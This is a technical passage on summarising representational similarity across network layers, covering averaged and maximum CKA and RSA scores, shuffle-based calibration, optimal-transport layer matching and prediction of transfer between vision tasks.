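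Separate networks may have different numbers of layers, so some researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and average all the scores. For two networks of 32 layers, only 32 of the 1,024 scores compare layers at the same depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the nearest neighbours of the same prompts across 24 language models and found that layers at similar relative depths matched best. Most of the scores in the average therefore come from pairs of layers that one would not expect to match.

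Averaging so many scores also makes the results for different pairs of networks look alike. In Klause and Bunzel's data, the scores for single pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The means of whole tables ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Klause and Bunzel took this narrow range as a sign that the networks' activations do not differ widely, but averaging would narrow the range anyway. The mean of just 16 independent scores would have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each table contains many more than 16.

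When Klause and Bunzel averaged only the scores within five layers of the table's diagonal, the means ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. The range narrowed as they included scores further from the diagonal. But a wider range doesn't guarantee a more useful score. The two kinds of mean gave similar results when they were used to predict how often images altered to fool one network would also fool another.

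Averaging a table along only one axis loses less information than averaging along both. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the layers within a model and averaged each layer's CKA with all the layers. These averages still show where the representations change abruptly. Substituting a layer also tended to change the loss more if its average CKA was low.

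### Joining the layers before taking the cosine

Another way to get one number is to join a task's mean activations from all layers into a single long vector, then take the cosine between the two tasks' long vectors. This is not the same as averaging the cosines. If a_l and b_l are the two tasks' vectors at layer l, and c_l is their cosine, then

$$\cos_{\text{joined}}=\frac{\sum_l\|a_l\|\,\|b_l\|\,c_l}{\sqrt{\sum_l\|a_l\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_l\|b_l\|^2}}$$

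If each task's vectors from all layers are joined into one vector before taking the cosine, each layer's cosine is weighted by the product of the two tasks' vector lengths at that layer. Suppose two layers have cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, and both tasks' vectors have length 1 at the first layer and 10 at the second. The joined cosine is (1 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1)/101, or 0.11, whereas the mean of the two cosines is 0.5.

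If the lengths differ between tasks, the joined cosine can be low even when the tasks' vectors point in exactly the same direction at each layer. For example, if task A's vectors have lengths 1 and 10 at two layers, and task B's have lengths 10 and 1, the joined cosine is only 20/101, or about 0.20.

This matters in transformers because residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers, their length grows by about 4.5% per layer on average. If both tasks' mean vectors grew at that rate, the last 16 layers would have 77% of the weight in a joined cosine and the first 16 less than 5%. A joined cosine therefore mostly measures similarity in the late layers, which prepare the model's output.

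Scaling every layer's vector to length 1 before joining them solves the problem, because the cosine between the joined vectors then equals the mean of the layers' cosines. CKA and RSA scores computed separately at each layer don't have this problem, because uniform scaling doesn't change them. But joining several layers' activations before computing CKA has the same problem, because the layers with the most variance dominate the table of inner products.

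### Averaging over task pairs, prompts and models

A plotted profile is often itself an average over many pairs of tasks. If half the pairs have profile P and half have profile R, the average is 0.5 at every layer. The plot then shows profile Q, even though no pair has that profile.

Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Imagine ten pairs of tasks in a network with eleven layers. The similarity of each pair drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single step, after layer 1 for the first pair, after layer 2 for the second, and so on. The average falls by 0.08 per layer, which could wrongly suggest that the network separates the tasks in each pair gradually.

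The same can happen when researchers average over models. Pinier and colleagues found that the depth at which language models best represented abstract patterns varied across models with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Averaging curves that peak at different depths gives a lower and wider peak than the individual models have. Plotting against relative depth accounts for different numbers of layers, but the peaks can still fall at different relative depths.

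Shading the range of scores at each layer only partly solves the problem. For the mixture of P and R, the shaded band would run from 0.1 to 0.9 at every layer, which shows that the pairs disagree but not that each has a step in the middle. Plotting the individual curves faintly behind the average is better. To find where similarity drops, one can measure the depth at which it drops for each pair and then average those depths.

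When averaging over prompts, the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the cosine. In the earlier example, with a shared component of length 1 and a prompt-specific component of length 2, the means of two sets of 100 prompts had a cosine of 0.96, while two single prompts have a cosine of only about 0.2. If the prompt-specific component grew to length 3 in a later layer, the cosine between single prompts would halve to 0.1, but the cosine between means would fall only to 0.92. A profile based on single prompts can therefore fall steeply across layers while a profile based on mean task activations stays almost flat, so researchers should state which they are plotting.

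### When a score is not a distance

Averaging similarity scores assumes that the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 represents the same difference in similarity as the gap between 0.8 and 0.9, which may not be true. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers often use CCA, RSA and CKA only to rank, for example to say that network A is more like B than like C.

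They mainly object to clustering with such scores. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. So if A and B are both close to C, they must be fairly close to each other, and clustering methods rely on this. The usual dissimilarities based on CCA, RSA and CKA can violate the triangle inequality.

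In the earlier example with four photographs, networks X and Y each represented a different feature, and a third network represented both. The third had a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, so its dissimilarity to each (1 − CKA) is 0.29. The dissimilarity between X and Y is 1, much more than 0.29 + 0.29. A clustering algorithm might group all three because X and Y are both close to the third, although X and Y have nothing in common.

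Williams and colleagues found such violations in real data, at rates that varied between datasets. They compared recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, using 1 minus a regularised average canonical correlation as the dissimilarity. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 were involved in at least one violation with this measure, and 14 with RSA. In a collection of image networks with many different architectures, about 10% of the sampled pairs were involved in at least one violation. When they clustered the brain regions with the original dissimilarity and with a corrected version, the resulting trees were about 85% similar.

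The correction for CKA is to take the angle whose cosine is the score:

$$d(A,B)=\arccos\big(\text{CKA}(A,B)\big)$$

This is a true distance. In the example, the third network is 45° from both X and Y, and X and Y are 90° apart, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. The same conversion works for ordinary cosines between task vectors.

Williams and colleagues make their argument about clustering, but the choice of scale also affects averages over layers. If the scores in the table of profiles are CKA scores, the average angle is 55° for P and R but 60° for Q, so the three are no longer tied. A flat profile of 0.52 has a higher mean score than P but also a larger average angle, 59°. Which pair of tasks is more similar therefore depends on whether one averages the scores or the angles.

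One clear advantage of averaging angles is that the mean over layers satisfies the triangle inequality, because the angles at each layer do. Researchers can therefore use the mean angles to cluster tasks. However, ten degrees may still not represent the same difference between tasks in an early layer as in a late one. If the two scales rank task pairs differently, the mean is not a reliable way to rank them.

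### Summaries that keep more of the profile

Reporting one or two numbers alongside the mean can recover much of the information that averaging loses. The table adds a fourth profile, S, which has the plateau in the middle layers that often appears when language models process the same content in two languages.

| Profile | Mean | Standard deviation across layers | Slope per layer | Layers with the highest score |
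|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.32 | 1 and 2 |
| Q: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| R: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 3 and 4 |
| S: 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 and 3 |

The standard deviation distinguishes Q from the others but does not separate P, R and S. The slope of a straight line fitted through the scores separates P from R, but it is 0 for both Q and S because the rise and fall in S cancel out. The slope and standard deviation together distinguish all four.

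The depth of the peak, meaning the layer where similarity is highest, is unstable when many layers have similar scores. If twenty layers all score about 0.9, a little noise determines which one is highest. The depth is more meaningful if the same layers also score highest on a different sample of prompts. The score at the peak has other problems, which also affect methods that choose the best layer.

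Another option is to average the early, middle and late thirds separately. If profile S is stretched over twelve layers, its thirds average 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, so the plateau is still visible. The thirds of P, stretched the same way, average 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which looks like a gradual decline although the profile has a single step. The boundaries between thirds also may not match the layers where similarity changes. In Bloom-7.1B, which has 30 layers, similarity between languages was low from about layer 24, but the late third starts at layer 21 and so includes part of the plateau.

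Using more groups reduces this problem. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) compared models with copies trained to protect private data. The models had too many layers to report individually, so the study divided the layers into 15 or 17 groups and gave the median CKA for each group. Similarity was nearly perfect in the first groups and fell with depth. The median also keeps a single unusual layer from changing a group's score much.

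Researchers with many pairs of tasks can cluster the profiles themselves. Each profile is a list of D numbers, so the Euclidean distance between two profiles obeys the triangle inequality even if the scores in them came from a measure that doesn't. The Euclidean distance from P is 0.8 to Q, 1.13 to S and 1.6 to R. Clustering by correlation would group profiles that have the same shape at different heights, but the correlation is undefined for a flat profile and mostly noise for a nearly flat one.

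This works only if real profiles fall into a few types, and studies of other layer-by-layer measurements suggest they might. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well the representations at each layer supported a range of text tasks. Performance on classification, retrieval and judging similarity rose, dipped in the middle layers and recovered near the top. Performance stayed almost constant for reranking search results and generally improved with depth for clustering texts. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measured the average distance between inputs at each layer of 58 models. This distance rose and then fell in language models, rose throughout in vision models, and stayed high in models of three-dimensional shapes. Neither study measured the similarity between tasks, so direct evidence is still needed that similarity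 profiles fall into types.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) avoids reducing the comparison to a few numbers. It treats each layer as a point and the network as a path through those points, using distances from the family Williams and colleagues proposed. This keeps the order of the layers, but comparing two paths still requires a rule for matching their points.

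### Four summaries of the same table

The choice between summaries would matter less if they always ranked cases in the same order. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tested whether they do, using tables of CKA scores between the layers of a single language model. They recorded activations on 10,000 passages of web text, averaged them over the tokens in each passage, and compared every layer with every other.

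Their main summary, effective depth, is meant to express how varied a model's layers are. It is 1 if all the layers have identical representations, and equals the number of layers if none resemble each other. To calculate it, the researchers average the CKA of layers that are one apart, two apart and so on, then combine these averages with weights that shrink as the gap grows. The weights exactly offset the smaller number of pairs at larger gaps, so the formula simplifies to

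$$\text{effective depth}=\frac{D^2}{\sum_{i,j}\text{CKA}(i,j)}$$

Effective depth is 1 divided by the mean of the whole table of CKA values between layers, including its diagonal. For example, OLMo-2-7B has an effective depth of 1.15, so its layers have an average CKA of 0.87.

Gahtan and colleagues compared effective depth with three other summaries on thirteen models. Two of these, the participation ratio and effective rank, are calculated from the eigenvalues of the table, with effective rank based on their entropy. The third counts how often the CKA between neighbouring layers falls below 0.95. All four ranked the models in roughly the same order. Effective depth, participation ratio and effective rank had rank correlations above 0.98 with one another, while the threshold count was noisier.

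This agreement is less reassuring for depth profiles than it seems, because the three summaries that agreed most closely all ignore the order of the layers. Shuffling the layers changes neither the mean of the table nor its eigenvalues. Only the threshold count depends on which layers are neighbours.

The ordering also partly depends on how the researchers scaled the scores. They report that deeper models have lower effective depth, but this is true only after they divide by the number of layers. Before that, the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B has an effective depth of 1.34, higher than the 1.08 of the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B. Dividing all four summaries by each model's number of layers pushes them towards the same ordering.

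The tables also compare layers within one model rather than tasks. An equivalent test for tasks would rank many task pairs by several summaries of their depth profiles, including some that depend on layer order.

Gahtan and colleagues' other checks show that an average can be precise but hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first token position reaches about 310 times the usual length at layer 2, which can make it dominate an average over tokens. When the researchers divided each token's vector by its length before averaging, their reported effective depth implies that the table's mean CKA rose from 0.68 to 0.88. Resampling the passages gave a 95% interval of only 0.676 to 0.681, but that interval doesn't account for how the tokens are averaged, which mattered far more than the choice of passages.

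A high mean can also come from the architecture. If the residual stream started at zero and every layer added an unrelated update of equal size, the CKA between layer i and a later layer j would be i/j. The mean of the table for a model with D layers would then be (D + 1)/(2D), which is always above 0.5. Gahtan and colleagues therefore compare each model with this reference, and warn against concluding from a low effective depth that most layers are unused.

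### When a mean is enough

The mean is reliable for ranking two pairs of tasks if one pair scores higher at every layer, because that pair will have the higher mean whichever layers the researcher records and whatever weights they use. If each pair scores higher at some layers, the ranking depends on the weights.

In the earlier example with tasks A, B and C, the profile for B and C lies below the other two at all four layers, so that pair ranks last under any mean. The profiles for A and B and for A and C cross between layers 2 and 3, so their tie at 0.60 depends on weighting the four layers equally. With real data, a small crossing may be noise, so one should resample the inputs, recompute the similarity at every layer and check whether the crossing persists.

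Some collections of networks may have few crossings. Williams and colleagues compared 2,000 image networks with different architectures at each of five layers, and found that networks close at one layer were likely to be close at the other four. Averaging over those layers would lose little information about which networks are alike. However, these networks all performed the same task, and crossings are probably more common between tasks that diverge at different depths.

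A mean is also adequate to describe a single profile that is flat to within the noise, or as a first screen when there are too many profiles to inspect. For 20 tasks at five depths, it reduces 950 scores to 190. But a pair with the profile 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 has a mean of only 0.3 and might be screened out, although its first layer may be a good candidate for sharing. An engineer looking for early layers to share should average only those layers, and deciding where the tasks should branch requires a score for each possible branching point.

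## Picking the best layer or matching layers between networks

Because a mean can hide a strong similarity at a single depth, researchers who don't know in advance where two networks will be most alike often search every pair of layers and report the highest score. For networks A and B, this is

$$T_{\max}=\max_{l,\,l'}\,S(l,l')$$

where S(l, l′) is the similarity of layer l in A to layer l′ in B. If the networks have L_A and L_B layers, the search covers M = L_A L_B pairs. A high maximum is meant to show that some layer of A resembles some layer of B. However, it tends to rise with the number of pairs searched, even when the networks have nothing in common.

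### Why the best score rises with the size of the search

If the scores between unrelated layers are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is about μ + 1.5σ for 10 layer pairs and μ + 2.5σ for 100. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs, for which the expected maximum is about μ + 3.2σ.

Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues therefore derive a bound that doesn't need independence. They assume only that the chance of a score at least t above μ is no more than exp(−t²/2σ²), which holds for any measure with a fixed range if σ is large enough. The chance that at least one of M scores is that high is then at most M exp(−t²/2σ²). This limit drops below 1 when t passes σ√(2 log M) and shrinks quickly after that. Adding up the probabilities over all values of t gives, for two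 or more pairs,

$$E[T_{\max}]\;\le\;\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log M}}\;\le\;\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Doubling the depth of two 32-layer networks quadruples the number of layer pairs, M, but raises √(log M) by only about 10%. Correlations between layers make the actual rise even smaller.

Whether the rise matters depends on σ. Shuffling the inputs of one network gives ordinary CKA a standard deviation of about √2/n on n inputs, provided that the participation ratios are much smaller than n. Searching 1,024 independent pairs would therefore raise the expected maximum by only about 0.01 with 500 inputs, but by about 0.09 with 50.

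Some layers have higher chance baselines than others, which is a bigger problem. If most layers have a participation ratio of 20 but one layer in each network has a ratio of 100, the baseline on 500 inputs is 0.20 for that pair and 0.04 for a pair of typical layers. A search between unrelated networks will then almost always pick the pair with the higher baseline. Debiased CKA removes the difference in baselines, but the maximum of many debiased scores is still above zero on average.

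### Correcting the maximum by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct the maximum by repeating the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer of A to every layer of B, and record the observed maximum, T_obs.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of B, leaving A unchanged. Each photograph's activations in A now face a random photograph's activations in B.
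3. Recompute the whole table and record its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, at least 200 times.
5. Put the observed maximum and all the shuffled ones in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
6. Rescale the observed maximum so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

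With 200 shuffles there are 201 maxima, including the observed one, and the threshold is the eleventh highest. If the networks are unrelated, the observed maximum will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time.

The rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose one pair of networks has a maximum of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40, and a wider pair has a maximum of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.25, so the pair with the lower raw score ranks higher. Dividing by 1 − τ also magnifies small errors when the threshold τ is close to 1, by a factor of five for the wider pair. Adding inputs to lower the threshold is better than relying on the rescaling.

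Every layer of B must receive the same shuffle, because this preserves the resemblance between B's layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the chance scores more independent of each other than the real scores are, which would usually make the threshold too high.

Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work either. About 5% of unrelated pairs exceed their own thresholds by chance, or about 51 of 1,024, and the maximum will usually come from one of them. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this using layers of random numbers with eight times as many neurons as inputs. As they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, both the raw maximum and the maximum of separately corrected scores rose, but the maximum stayed stable when they calibrated the whole search.

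The procedure takes little compute for CKA, because shuffling the inputs only rearranges the rows and columns of an already computed table. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, or roughly 20 seconds for 1,024 pairs. The same steps work for other summaries, such as the average of the ten best scores.

### A test on image and language models

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and another text. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions, taking the maximum similarity over layers for each of the 204 pairs of models. They then correlated this maximum with the language model's capability.

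| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that they increasingly agree on the overall arrangement. The first conclusion has stronger support than the second. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and it is uncertain because the 204 pairs include only 12 different language models. Still, calibration removed a large part of the trend in CKA and almost none of the trend in neighbour overlap.

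A September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that this comparison confuses two differences. Neighbour overlap is more local than CKA, but it also ignores exact distances, so either property could explain the results. The study therefore tested a measure that also ignores exact distances but is meant to be global. For each model, it connected all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counted how many links two models' trees share.

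On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, the overlap between trees also generally rose with model capability. Requiring the shared links to have similar lengths lowered the scores for both measures and flattened the trend. With a moderate requirement, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

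The evidence on distances is fairly convincing, but the minimum spanning tree is a weak test of global structure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The rank correlation of 0.97 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap across the model pairs is therefore unsurprising.

### Better reference points for tasks

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, although the trends in the two measures differed. Shuffling destroys every connection between the two networks' responses to an input, so scoring above the shuffled baseline shows only that both networks represent some of the same information about the inputs. It doesn't show that their tasks are related, because two networks that receive the same photographs will nearly always pass this test. Both may respond to brightness,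 for example, or to whether the scene is indoors.

Shuffling within groups gives a stricter comparison. In the earlier example, two networks had a CKA of 0.99 on a mixture of street scenes and medical scans only because both could tell the two kinds of image apart. Shuffling the street scenes among themselves and the scans among themselves preserves this distinction, so the shuffled scores are also about 0.99 and the calibrated score is close to 0. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for a different reason, which is that their guarantee requires interchangeable inputs, and several frames from one video, for example, aren't interchangeable.

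Comparing other networks on the same inputs gives more reference scores. The score for two untrained networks reflects the similarity produced by the inputs and architecture alone. The score for networks trained on unrelated tasks also reflects features that almost any training would produce. The score for two networks trained on the same task from different random weights indicates how high a score one can reasonably expect. The scores below are invented, and each is the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.

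| Comparison | Best CKA |
|---|---|
| Task A and task B | 0.80 |
| Task A and task B, threshold from shuffled inputs | 0.10 |
| Two untrained networks | 0.55 |
| Task A and an unrelated task | 0.72 |
| Task A twice, with different random seeds | 0.85 |

Tasks A and B score 0.78 when calibrated against shuffled inputs, and 0.62 on a scale where the unrelated task is 0 and a second network for task A is 1. If the unrelated task had scored 0.79 instead of 0.72, the second score would fall to 0.17, but the first would not change. The second scale is therefore much more informative about the tasks.

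The reference score from untrained networks needs to be computed on real inputs. Gröger and colleagues passed random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Not all untrained networks will give this result. If the inputs have q independent features of equal variance, and each network is a random linear map to p neurons, the CKA on a very large sample is about p/(p + q). This is close to 0 when there are far more features than neurons, and 0.5 when the numbers are equal. Photographs usually have a few dominant features, which makes high scores more likely, as with Cui and colleagues' effectively random networks.

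Deciding which tasks are unrelated takes judgement, so it is better to use several unrelated tasks and report the range of scores. Every reference pair must also go through the same search over layers, because comparing the best of 1,024 scores for A and B with a single score for an unrelated task would favour A and B. If the networks for A and B started from the same pretrained weights, the reference networks should too.

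With several networks per task, one can test whether the task matters more than the random seed. For two tasks with five networks each, the researcher subtracts the average similarity between tasks from the average similarity within tasks, then repeats the calculation for every way of dividing the ten networks into two groups of five. There are 126 such divisions, so if the division by task gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Three networks per task give only 10 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. A significant difference shows that training on the two tasks changes the representations in different ways, but a nonsignificant one may just mean that there were too few networks.

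These tests can't be applied directly to mean task activations in a single language model. Shuffling the prompts within a task leaves its average unchanged, and there is no second network with another seed. The best available comparison is probably with other task pairs in the same model, choosing the best layer separately for each pair. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and calculating the cosine on the other half also prevents noise in the choice of prompts from inflating the result.

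Even a calibrated maximum gives little information about the depth at which two networks are similar. The maximum is 0.9 whether the networks reach that score only in the first layer, only in the last layer or in every layer. The best score may also come from comparing an early layer of one network with a late layer of the other. Researchers should therefore report which layers produced it. If the networks have the same architecture, researchers can instead compare only layers at the same depth.

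### Matching all the layers at once

Researchers sometimes find the best match in network B for every layer of network A, rather than a single best pair. Several layers of A may have the same best match, while other layers of B have none. Matching from B to A may also give different pairs.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers jointly. Optimal transport is a way of moving a fixed amount of weight from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are layers, and the cost C(l, m) measures how poorly layer l of A matches layer m of B. To calculate this cost, Shah and Khosla first use optimal transport to match the neurons in the two layers by how their responses correlate across inputs. They then choose layer weights P(l, m) that minimise the total cost:

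$$\min_P\sum_{l,m}P(l,m)\,C(l,m),\qquad \sum_m P(l,m)=\frac{1}{L},\qquad \sum_l P(l,m)=\frac{1}{M}$$

In this formula, L and M are the numbers of layers in A and B, and no weight can be negative. All layers of A must have the same total weight, and so must all layers of B. In the example below, A has two layers and B has three. Each cell gives a weight, with an invented cost in brackets.

| | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, layer 3 | Total weight |
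|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | 1/3 (0.2) | 1/6 (0.4) | 0 (0.7) | 1/2 |
| A, layer 2 | 0 (0.6) | 1/6 (0.4) | 1/3 (0.3) | 1/2 |
| Total weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The total cost is 0.30, the lowest possible with these numbers. The two layers of A share the middle layer of B, which would have no match if each layer of A were matched only to its best match in B. When the networks have the same number of layers, the best solution is a one-to-one matching. The method doesn't force early layers to match early layers, so it is informative when they do.

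Shah and Khosla score the match by predicting each neuron's responses from the matched neurons in the other network. They correlate the predictions with the true responses on inputs not used for the matching, then average over neurons and layers. The table averages their results over six pairs of language models and six pairs of people who had viewed the same images in a brain scanner, with brain regions taking the place of layers for the people.

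| Data | Joint matching | Best match for each layer separately | Joint matching with layers reassigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Brain regions | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In the brain data, joint matching usually paired each region with the same region in the other person. Separate matching did not, although its score was nearly equal. Reassigning the regions at random almost halved the score. In the language models, joint matching mostly paired early layers with early layers and late with late. But random reassignment lowered the score only slightly, and it still beat separate matching in four of the six pairs. So part of joint matching's advantage probably comes from combining several layers in each prediction rather than from finding the right ones, and a high score for two language models is weak evidence that their layers correspond.

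Matching individual neurons is also questionable for separate transformers, whose coordinates needn't correspond. Shah and Khosla addressed this for vision transformers by adding a version that allows rotations. Without rotations, joint matching scored higher than separate matching in only five of ten pairs of vision models. With rotations, it scored higher in all ten, averaging 0.70 against 0.45. However, allowing rotations sometimes lowered the score for separate matching sharply, in one pair from 0.62 to 0.28. Extra freedom should not worsen the fit to the data used for matching, so the separate method may have overfitted or optimised an objective that didn't suit the final score. The size of the difference between joint and separate matching is therefore hard to interpret. Rotations required too much computation to use on the language models.

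None of these experiments compared networks trained on different tasks, where the equal-weight rule could mislead. If two such networks are similar only in their early layers, the rule still requires all the weight of the late layers to be assigned. The weights would then look like a complete correspondence, even though the late layers match poorly. Detecting this requires looking at the costs along with the weights, or reporting the prediction score for each layer. The overall score is again a mean over layers, so it doesn't show whether the good matches were early or late.

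### Merging layers before comparing networks

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, merge several layers of each network into one table and compare the two tables. For each chosen layer, they take the centred table of inner products that CKA uses, scale it, and add 1/n to each entry, where n is the number of inputs, so that no entry is negative and every row sums to 1. Each row then gives the probabilities of a random step from one input to another, with steps to similar inputs more likely. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The final score is the CKA between the two networks' products.

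The algebra is simpler than the random walk suggests. If K_l is the centred table for layer l, the added constants cancel in the multiplication, apart from a single uniform term that CKA removes when it centres the tables. Up to scale, each network's merged table is therefore

$$K_r\,K_{r-1}\cdots K_1$$

for r chosen layers. Multiplication strengthens the distinctions between inputs that are large in every layer and weakens the rest. In the earlier example with four photographs, a layer [3X, Y] had a CKA of 0.11 with a layer that represented only Y. If both networks have two such layers, the merged score falls to 0.01, because the variance of X relative to Y is now counted twice.

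Multiplying the layers' tables can remove a feature that is missing from one chosen layer. If a network represents only X in its first layer and only Y in its second, and X and Y are uncorrelated, the product of the two tables is zero and the score is undefined. For tasks that share early features but not late ones, merging all the layers would tend to hide the shared features.

Khandait and Gerken tested the method on ReSi, the benchmark for similarity measures. For each architecture, they took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and checked whether networks with more similar representations also had more similar accuracy. The table gives the correlation for each architecture. The networks in the first two rows classified film reviews, and the others classified photographs.

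| Architecture | CKA on the last hidden layer | CKA on merged layers | Best of the 24 existing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| VGG-11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

When the test used similarity in the networks' output probabilities instead, merging raised the correlation for SmolLM2 from 0.52 to 0.66 but lowered it for BERT from 0.48 to 0.40. The task on a harder benchmark from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt was to predict how BERT models differ in accuracy on unusual test questions. The merged score had rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.20 on two sets of questions, compared with at most 0.24 and 0.12 for the other measures.

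These results suggest that middle layers can contain useful information that the last layer lacks, at least in language models. But each ReSi correlation was computed from only 45 pairs of ten networks, so a difference such as 0.43 against 0.35 could easily be due to chance. Khandait and Gerken also chose different layers for each test and architecture. For BERT, they merged layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to predict accuracy, but only layers 11 and 12 to predict outputs. BERT's 13 recorded representations allow 8,191 selections, and if the results influenced the choice, the scores are inflated in the same way as an uncorrected maximum. Because the networks within each comparison all performed the same task, the tests don't show whether merged scores can distinguish related tasks from unrelated ones.

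As more layers' tables are multiplied together, the entries of the product approach the same value, so Khandait and Gerken merge at most eight layers. The merged table doesn't show which of those layers made two networks look alike or different. A researcher can partly work this out by leaving out one layer at a time and recalculating the score, which would also show whether a single layer had removed a feature that the others share.

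## Predicting transfer and deciding which layers tasks should share

Engineers can check whether similarity scores predict transfer, or show which layers to share, by training the networks and measuring the results. In vision, similarity at a well-chosen layer predicts transfer fairly well. There is less evidence for language tasks, and a 2026 result shows comparing activations alone can miss something that transfer depends on.

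### How Taskonomy measured transfer

In 2018, Zamir and colleagues measured transfer between the vision tasks in Taskonomy. They first trained one network per task, with an encoder that turned a photograph into a small grid of features and a decoder that turned those features into an answer, such as a depth map. The encoder was a ResNet-50 followed by a layer that compressed its 2,048 output channels to 8. Then, for many pairs of source and target tasks, they trained another network to perform the target task from the source encoder's compressed output.

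The results fill a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. Raw losses can't be compared across columns because they are on different scales, as with errors in estimating depth and errors in classifying scenes. Zamir and colleagues therefore also made a "winrate" table, which compares the sources for each target in pairs. Either table ranks the sources for a given target, and these rankings have become the standard that researchers try to reproduce with less computation.

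### Predicting the rankings with RSA

Dwivedi and Roig tried to predict these rankings without training any transfer networks. They recorded the encoders' compressed outputs on 500 photographs and computed an RSA score for every pair of tasks. For each of 17 target tasks, they ranked the sources by similarity and by transfer, and the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.76.

The most similar task was the best source for 7 of the 17 targets, one of the best three for 14 and one of the best five for 16. Choosing at random from the other 16 tasks would find the best source for about one target and one of the best five for about five. RSA is therefore good at producing a shortlist, but an engineer who needs the best source would still need to try several.

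These results come from only one point of the depth profile, the compressed output. Dwivedi and Roig chose this layer because tasks form three groups there, whereas nearly all tasks have similar representations in the first block. The groups are 2D tasks such as edge detection, 3D tasks such as depth estimation, and semantic tasks such as object classification. Taskonomy's transfer networks also take their input from the compressed output. The correlation of 0.76 supports measuring similarity at the layer that the new task will reuse, but it doesn't show that the mean or maximum of a profile would predict transfer equally well.

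RSA gives two tasks the same similarity score in either order, but transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Dwivedi and Roig argue that this doesn't matter, because they only rank the sources for one target at a time. This is mostly right, but a symmetric score can't reproduce every set of rankings. Suppose B is a better source than C for task A, C is better than A for task B, and A is better than B for task C. No symmetric score can match all three rankings, because A and B would have to be more similar than A and C, which would have to be more similar than B and C, which would have to be more similar than A and B.

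Comparing a new task with others requires a network trained on that task, but the network can be small and the training short. Dwivedi and Roig trained networks with only a few convolutional layers on about 10,000 images from a single building, and the similarity rankings from these networks had an average correlation of 0.85 with those from the full Taskonomy networks. On a new segmentation task, the ranking after a tenth of the training had a correlation of 0.88 with the final one.

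That new task was to label the objects in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The table shows some results of starting from different Taskonomy encoders, ordered by their similarity to the new task. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Starting point | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Object classification | 0.649 |
| Scene classification | 0.653 |
| Occlusion edges | 0.650 |
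| Semantic segmentation | 0.649 |
| Autoencoding | 0.590 |
| Vanishing points | 0.589 |
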